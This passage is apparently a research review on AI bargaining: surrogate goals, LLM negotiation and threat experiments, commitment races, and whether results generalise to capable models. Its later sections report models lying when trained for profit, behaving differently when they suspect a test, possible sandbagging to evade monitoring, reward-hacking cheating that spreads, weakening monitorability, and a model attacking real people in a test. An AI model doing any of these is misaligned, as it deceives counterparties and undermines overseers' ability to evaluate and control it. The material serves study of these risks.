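Alice does equally well either way. She gets what she wants 60% of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time. Bob does much better, because a failed negotiation no longer hurts him. The surrogate goal makes deadlock less destructive, but it doesn't make deadlock less likely or the division of the surplus fairer.

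This works only if the agent is as likely to give in to the new threat as to the original one. A clever agent might reason that burning money does Bob no harm and refuse every time. Alice would then go back to threatening to run the advertisements. So the agent must credibly commit to treating the harmless threat as if it were harmful. Even then, Alice has no reason to switch, because both threats work equally well for her. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats to run the advertisements.

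#### Four ways to build a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he pays for a listing in its directory. Each scenario had a second version, in which the company threatened to burn the same amount of its own money instead, and a third with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They aimed to make a model give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it normally gave in to the harmful one, without changing anything else about its behaviour.

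They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer money-burning threats as it would answer harmful ones.
- A three-step procedure first asked the model whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote it as the corresponding harmful threat, and then answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.
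- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The fresh conversation keeps the model from knowing that the original threat was harmless. If the rewriting is accurate, the model cannot treat the two threats differently.

Fine-tuning came closest to the desired responses, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and the three-step procedure had fewer side effects. In 1,216 test situations where money might burn but no one made a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Smaller changes are better here because a surrogate goal should not lead a model to save banknotes at Bob's expense when there is no threat.

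Alice could not choose which threat to make in any of the experiments. The experiments show that a designer can get a model to respond as required to a written scenario, but they do not test whether another bargainer would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats.

#### What the models did with threats beforehand

While preparing the experiment, the researchers also noticed that some models in early tests seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats about as readily as to harmful ones.

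The main experiment would have been useless with models that never gave in to threats or gave in to nearly all of them, because such models already treat all threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts to produce more varied behaviour. The new prompts told models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly or unbelievable ones, with examples of each. Because of these instructions, and because the models tested (including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) date from 2023 and 2024, the main experiment doesn't show how often current models would give in without such prompts.

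The two habits seen in these early observations create opposite problems in bargaining. Anyone who knows that a model never gives in has little reason to threaten it, but the model will deadlock with an opponent that has already committed itself. Anyone can exploit a model that gives in to pointless threats, even without the power to hurt it. The researchers suggest that such models may be following a pattern in their training text, where people who make odd threats usually have some reason to think they will work. For example, someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread may do so because the listener dreads salty bread.

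### Training language models to bargain for profit

The language models discussed so far in this section mostly relied on habits from general training. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) also trained models directly on bargaining profit. In their game, a buyer and a seller haggle over an everyday item such as a bag of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The seller's lowest acceptable price is always below the buyer's highest, so there is always a surplus to share.

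The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. In all five untrained models, the side that knew both limits got less of the surplus when the other side did not, though the effect was weaker in some models. In theory, a seller who knows the buyer's limit should be able to capture most of the surplus. But when two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer got 70% of the surplus and the seller got 29%. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller got 68%.

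Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the informed side moved towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening price. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay at most $2.50 has little reason to ask for more, while a seller who doesn't know might start at $3. If both sides then concede at a similar pace, the uninformed seller gets the better price. Ignorance can therefore act like a mild commitment, because the uninformed seller opens with a demand that an informed one would have ruled out. Since 97.5% to 100% of these negotiations ended in a deal, neither side was holding to its demand very firmly.

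The informed models also tried to mislead their partners. A judge model rated them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant lying outright, 2 meant only withholding information, and 4 meant helping the other side even at their own expense. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed models were slightly too trusting. Even so, the untrained models gained little from their dishonesty.

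Reinforcement learning on bargaining profit got the models better deals but made them less honest. The researchers found the same effect in several training set-ups. This makes sense because the reward depended only on the price, so lying about one's limit did not reduce the reward unless the other side stopped believing the lie.

After being trained together, the buyer and the seller bargained aggressively, in a way that favoured the seller rather than producing an even split, and total welfare was lower than with the untrained models. Total welfare in this game is the whole surplus if there is a deal and zero if there isn't, whatever the price, so it can fall only if more negotiations fail.

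By contrast, when Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of models on Chicken, one player learned to give way. In a haggling game where price limits are private, the buyer cannot easily tell whether a high price is a bluff or the seller's real minimum, so some failed deals are hard to avoid. Even so, an untrained pair of the same kind of agent reached agreement almost every time.

The result bears on binding commitments only indirectly, because the trained seller could still lower its price at any point before the deadline. But its habit of making high demands may work somewhat like a commitment, as the habit of refusing did for Chang's networks. The study did not give the models a device for fixing their price in advance, but if they had one, the reward would favour using it whenever doing so raised their profit.

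### How long pressure keeps working

A listener that believes a doubtful claim once may not believe it the tenth time. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) measured this in a public competition where hundreds of entrants played economic games against a changing pool of software agents and people. Galat and Rizoiu's own agents chose their moves by fixed rules, without a language model, so the results are about how others respond to pressure.

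In one game, a seller offers a buyer 20 items, one at a time. Only the seller knows whether an item is good, and it can either recommend the item or not. If the seller recommends all the good items and some of the bad ones, a recommendation still tells the buyer something. A buyer who knows the seller's policy should follow its recommendations as long as the share of bad items it recommends is no higher than

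p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1),

where p is the probability that an item is good, v is what a good item is worth to the buyer, and c is the price. Suppose that a third of the items are good and a good item is worth twice its price. The formula gives one half. Out of six items, the seller can recommend the two good ones and two of the four bad ones, and the buyer just breaks even. If it recommends a third bad item, the buyer should stop listening.

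In more than 7,000 games, Galat and Rizoiu randomly varied how many bad items their sellers recommended. Where the formula allowed the seller to recommend everything, doing so raised sales from 61% of items to 81%, about half the increase that theory predicts. Where the formula did not allow it, recommending everything reduced sales by about 7 percentage points. In theory, those buyers should have stopped buying altogether, so they were too trusting.

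Buyers lost trust in sellers who recommended everything, taking 78% of items in the first round but 46% by the sixth, the same share as from honest sellers. Sellers got most of the benefit of exaggerating in the first few rounds, before buyers had learned much about them.

The pool also became tougher in the bargaining game. Over 18 hours, the same named opponents went from accepting 45% of the researchers' nearly equal offers to accepting 33%. The researchers do not establish why, and the other agents may have been changing their strategies for reasons unrelated to the researchers' play. A measurement of how much an agent can demand may therefore be out of date within a day.

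The clearest difference between unenforced pressure and a binding commitment is that past dishonesty weakens only the pressure. A buyer who has caught a seller exaggerating can discount whatever the seller says next. But a player in the 7/3 game who sees that its opponent has bound itself to demand 7 can only take 3 units or get nothing, however often the opponent has lied before.

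## What the experiments can say about more capable systems

Most of the language models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones now in use. The Claude model in CoopEval, for example, was Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's latest is Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* calls the world's most powerful model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (2026) reports that when Anthropic had models search source code for 21 known bugs, Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Of the nine bugs that no model could recall from its training, they found none, one and five, respectively.

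Finding bugs is a different skill from bargaining, but it requires working out what unfamiliar code will do, and so does checking what another agent's program commits that agent to.

### The same games across model generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, with five trials of each pairing. The other nine, including the three newest (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), played only against fixed strategies, with one trial each.

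In the Nash demand game, the Claude models demanded 32% to 41% of the total, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When the smaller models played one another, their average demands were mostly between 32% and 51%, well below the 70% in the 7/3 game. Two players who each demand 36% leave 28% of the total unclaimed, an outcome that doesn't fit aggression, deadlock or a sensible convention.

But these averages depend on the opponent. Against an opponent that always demands 60%, a model does best by asking for 40%, so a low average may reflect good adaptation rather than a general tendency to ask for little.

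The models also seem timid in Chicken. Twenty of the 25 went straight, the risky move, in fewer than 9% of rounds. So at least 11 of the 16 models that played one another swerved more than 91% of the time. Unless the penalty for crashing was very large, their partners could have gained by going straight, but most of them rarely did. Affonso suggests that training discourages extreme outputs. If so, the models' restraint is weak evidence of whether they would hold back once they recognised the advantage.

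Affonso also included an alternating-offers game, in which players take turns proposing a split while the amount shrinks, but reported no separate result for it.

Newer models cooperated more than older ones in some model families and less in others. Across the ten games that tested cooperation, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Among OpenAI's larger models, the rate fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Extrapolating from any of these series would be unwise. Cooperation rates also didn't predict how much a model demanded in bargaining, so a trend in cooperation would not establish a trend in bargaining demands.

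Within the Claude family, the larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and the small Haiku models about 40%. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation increases with capability, but the two groups faced different opponents. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of opponents and responded to each as it did in the experiment, a little under half the gap would have disappeared. This correction is rough because opponents also respond to how a model treats them.

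Models with similar average cooperation rates can behave very differently when retaliation is no longer possible. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, while Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in the ninth and 57% in the tenth. Gemini evidently looked ahead to the end of the game. A binding commitment is often a one-off decision, so a model's behaviour in the final round may be a better guide to how it would use a commitment device than its average over the game.

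### Do models bargain like people?

The Claude models offered 40% to 50% in Affonso's ultimatum games, close to the human average of 40%. A model could make such offers because it expects the responder to reject a lower one, or because it has read that people usually offer about this much. Only a model that was anticipating rejection would change its offers when the responder's position changed.

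*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) includes a test of responders that helps to separate these explanations. The study used twelve open models, all run on a single consumer graphics card. Responders faced nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, in both the ordinary game and a new version. In the new version, refusing earned them 40 points, so they should have refused any lower offer.

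Only the one model trained specifically to reason set its threshold where the payoffs required. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Three never had a clear threshold. Another had one only in the new version, at the typical human value instead of 40.

Most of these models would therefore misjudge how much a better disagreement payoff improves their bargaining position. Their willingness to accept a poor offer is weak evidence about whether a model that does the calculation would accept one. The result also suggests that reasoning matters, but it is based on one reasoning model that completed only part of the study's wider set of tests.

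Some apparent conventions also depended partly on the order in which options were listed. In a game where groups of agents had to settle on a shared name, all the agents normally saw the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. In a separate test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A fair convention that depends on agents responding to order in the same way may break down when a newer model that responds differently replaces one of them.

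### What a commitment race requires

Even the most capable model cannot enter a commitment race if the rules do not allow one. Both agents must be able to bind themselves without the other's consent, choose when to do so, and verify each other's commitments. They must also foresee those commitments, or they would have no reason to hurry.

| Design | Can an agent bind itself alone? | Does it choose when? | Can the other side verify it? | Do agents foresee commitments? |
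|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts between reinforcement learners | No, apart from programmed retaliation in Diplomacy | Mostly not | Yes | Some methods predict the other side's response |
| Opponent shaping | In effect, by adapting more slowly | No, the training schedule decides | Through repeated play | They anticipate the partner's learning |
| Separately trained agents | In effect, through fixed policies | No, the designer decides | Through repeated play | Mostly not |
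| A prompt that forbids concessions | Yes, but the experimenter imposes it | No | No | Not tested |
| Contracts and votes between language models | No | Mostly not | Yes | To some extent |
| Open-source programs | Yes, for one match | No, both submit together | Yes, by reading code | Possible, but not tested directly |
| Unenforced promises and threats | No | Sometimes | No | Often, when prompted |

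No design in the table has all four features. The open-source games come closest, but the agents could not choose when to commit. Opponent shaping produced the clearest aggressive commitments, but the researchers controlled the timing there too.

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because an agent may fail to foresee a commitment even when it is able to. In Ali's voting games, the proposer often chose a plan that another group was certain to reject, even though the proposer could see all the payoffs. An agent that misses this is unlikely to plan around a commitment that its opponent hasn't yet made. A more capable agent would probably be better at both predicting rejections and planning around future commitments.

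### Better commitments or faster ones

The post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes several abilities that could make bargaining between advanced AI systems safer. One agent could verify another's commitments using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Software could keep an agent's initial demand separate from a conditional rule for renegotiating it. Developers could put norms of impartiality into a published specification that others can audit.

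With such tools, agents could use the kind of conditional commitment that avoids deadlock in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Weaker agents might not think of these commitments or might be unable to check them, which is the best reason to expect more capable agents to do better than those in the experiments. The models in CoopEval also moved towards cooperation under selection pressure, though with devices that required consent.

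Capable agents could also design commitments that fail less badly. A reader's comment on the post proposes that each side punish an excessive demand by destroying part of what the other takes, in proportion to the excess. Suppose each player demands d of the ten units. Each first cuts the other down to what its own demand would leave, 10 − d, and then destroys a further half unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of d. If both do this, each finishes with x units, where

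x = (10 − d) − ½(d − x), which gives x = 20 − 3d.

If both demand 5.1 units, each gets 4.7, whereas two rigid commitments would have left them with nothing. If both demand 6, each gets 2. If both demand 7, the formula gives a negative number and they get nothing, just as they would with rigid commitments. Graduated punishment therefore protects agents whose ideas of a fair share differ slightly, but it wouldn't help two agents in the 7/3 game.

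The opposing argument is that the same tools would make aggressive commitments more credible. A method that proves an agent will follow a fair rule can also prove that it will never accept less than 7. More capable agents may also be quicker to notice the gain from moving first, and flexible agents are easy to exploit.

Better foresight in one agent could even make aggression more rewarding for the other. Suppose A can predict whether B will commit in the 7/3 game, is right 90% of the time, and always makes its own best response to the prediction. If B commits, A usually foresees this and waits, so B expects 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 units. If B waits, A usually foresees this and commits, so B expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2 units. B therefore does better by committing, as it would whenever A is right more than five-ninths of the time (about 56%). If both agents are this predictable and both reason as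 B does, they will both commit and get nothing.

The calculation assumes that A gives way to aggression it foresees. If A followed Yudkowsky's refusal rule instead, B would gain nothing by committing. So the effect of greater capability depends heavily on how an agent responds to an accurate prediction. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this, and greater accuracy alone doesn't determine the response.

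The order in which new abilities arrive may matter too. Agents may be able to prove that they are committed to a rigid demand before they can prove that they are committed to a conditional rule, because a rigid demand is simpler. Suppose both agents know that a device guaranteeing an even split will be available tomorrow, but either can bind itself to 7 today. The payoffs are the same as in the original 7/3 game, and the prospect of an even split doesn't reduce the temptation to demand 7.

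The post leaves out some influences that might restrain the agents, including their reputations and how their developers choose to train them. It also doesn't assume that the agents predict each other accurately or reach an equilibrium. Both sides of the argument are therefore plausible, and neither has much direct experimental support.

### Models that suspect a test

A newer model may also behave differently because it recognises the experiment as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that this could make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is in real use.

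According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

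The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% where they thought it was testing whether they could resist malicious instructions. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so models that guessed correctly may have read the warning more carefully. The researchers also matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

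The study did not involve negotiation, so applying this to bargaining is an inference. A model that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma might treat it as a test of cooperation and play fair. If told to maximise its points, it might treat the same game as a test of strategic skill and demand more. Two experiments with identical payoffs could then produce opposite results, and neither would show how the model negotiates for a customer.

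Models' awareness of being tested is probably a growing problem for these experiments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, researchers cannot correct bargaining results for the effect.

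Aggressive results should still count as evidence even if the model says it is only playing a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

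Fair play is weaker evidence when a model can easily tell it is being tested. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that a model could deliberately underperform in a test to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring. A model could similarly ask for an even split while it thinks researchers are watching and for more later. None of the bargaining studies provides evidence that a model has done this, but most could not have detected it.

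Reading a model's reasoning would be one way to find out. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. This would make models' reasoning a less reliable source of explanations in bargaining research, where Shi and colleagues, for instance, used it to judge whether models knew they were breaking promises. Experiments that change a payoff or a rule and observe what the model does depend less on its reasoning, though the model may still behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

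### What training might reward

The other difficulty is that future models will be trained differently. Researchers have begun to measure how training spreads particular traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how strongly the trait is associated with success, and changes in the trait as it is passed on.

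In one experiment, researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. Training tended to strengthen features that initially correlated with high reward and weaken those that correlated with low reward, but the initial correlation did not reliably predict the size of the change. A trait can therefore become more common because it accompanies success, even if nobody meant to reward it.

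The step from mathematics to bargaining is again an inference. In the 7/3 game, committing earns one unit less than waiting when partners commit 60% of the time, so training on that game alone would discourage committing. But suppose the game is one of ten equally common tasks, and a general habit of persisting earns one unit more in each of the other nine. Persistence then earns 0.8 units more on average, and training would strengthen it even though it lowers earnings in bargaining. More varied training could therefore favour a strategy that works in most environments over one suited to negotiation.

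This argument assumes that the model uses the same habit in all ten tasks. It might instead learn to persist when programming and to compromise when bargaining. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers, Qi and colleagues, deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model went on to cheat in other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It also misbehaved in other situations when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

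Bargaining experiments usually award points and tell the model to maximise them, so they resemble graded tasks. The model may therefore bargain more ruthlessly in an experiment than it would when helping a person sell a sofa. However, a company might well score its negotiating agent on the prices it obtains, and the experiment could then be the better guide to how that agent behaves.

Reinforcement learning does not always have the same effect on a model's motives. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that such training can make a model care more about pleasing its grader, but the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model. Predictions about how training will change bargaining may therefore have to be tested separately for each developer's methods.

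Good behavior learned in training can also carry over to other areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests in subjects the added training didn't cover. It also became more resistant to hostile prompts and harmful further training.

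A model that cannot be talked out of an even split has in effect committed to one. This commitment would protect it against an aggressive partner, but better fairness training could also make deadlocks harder to break between models whose developers disagree about what is fair.
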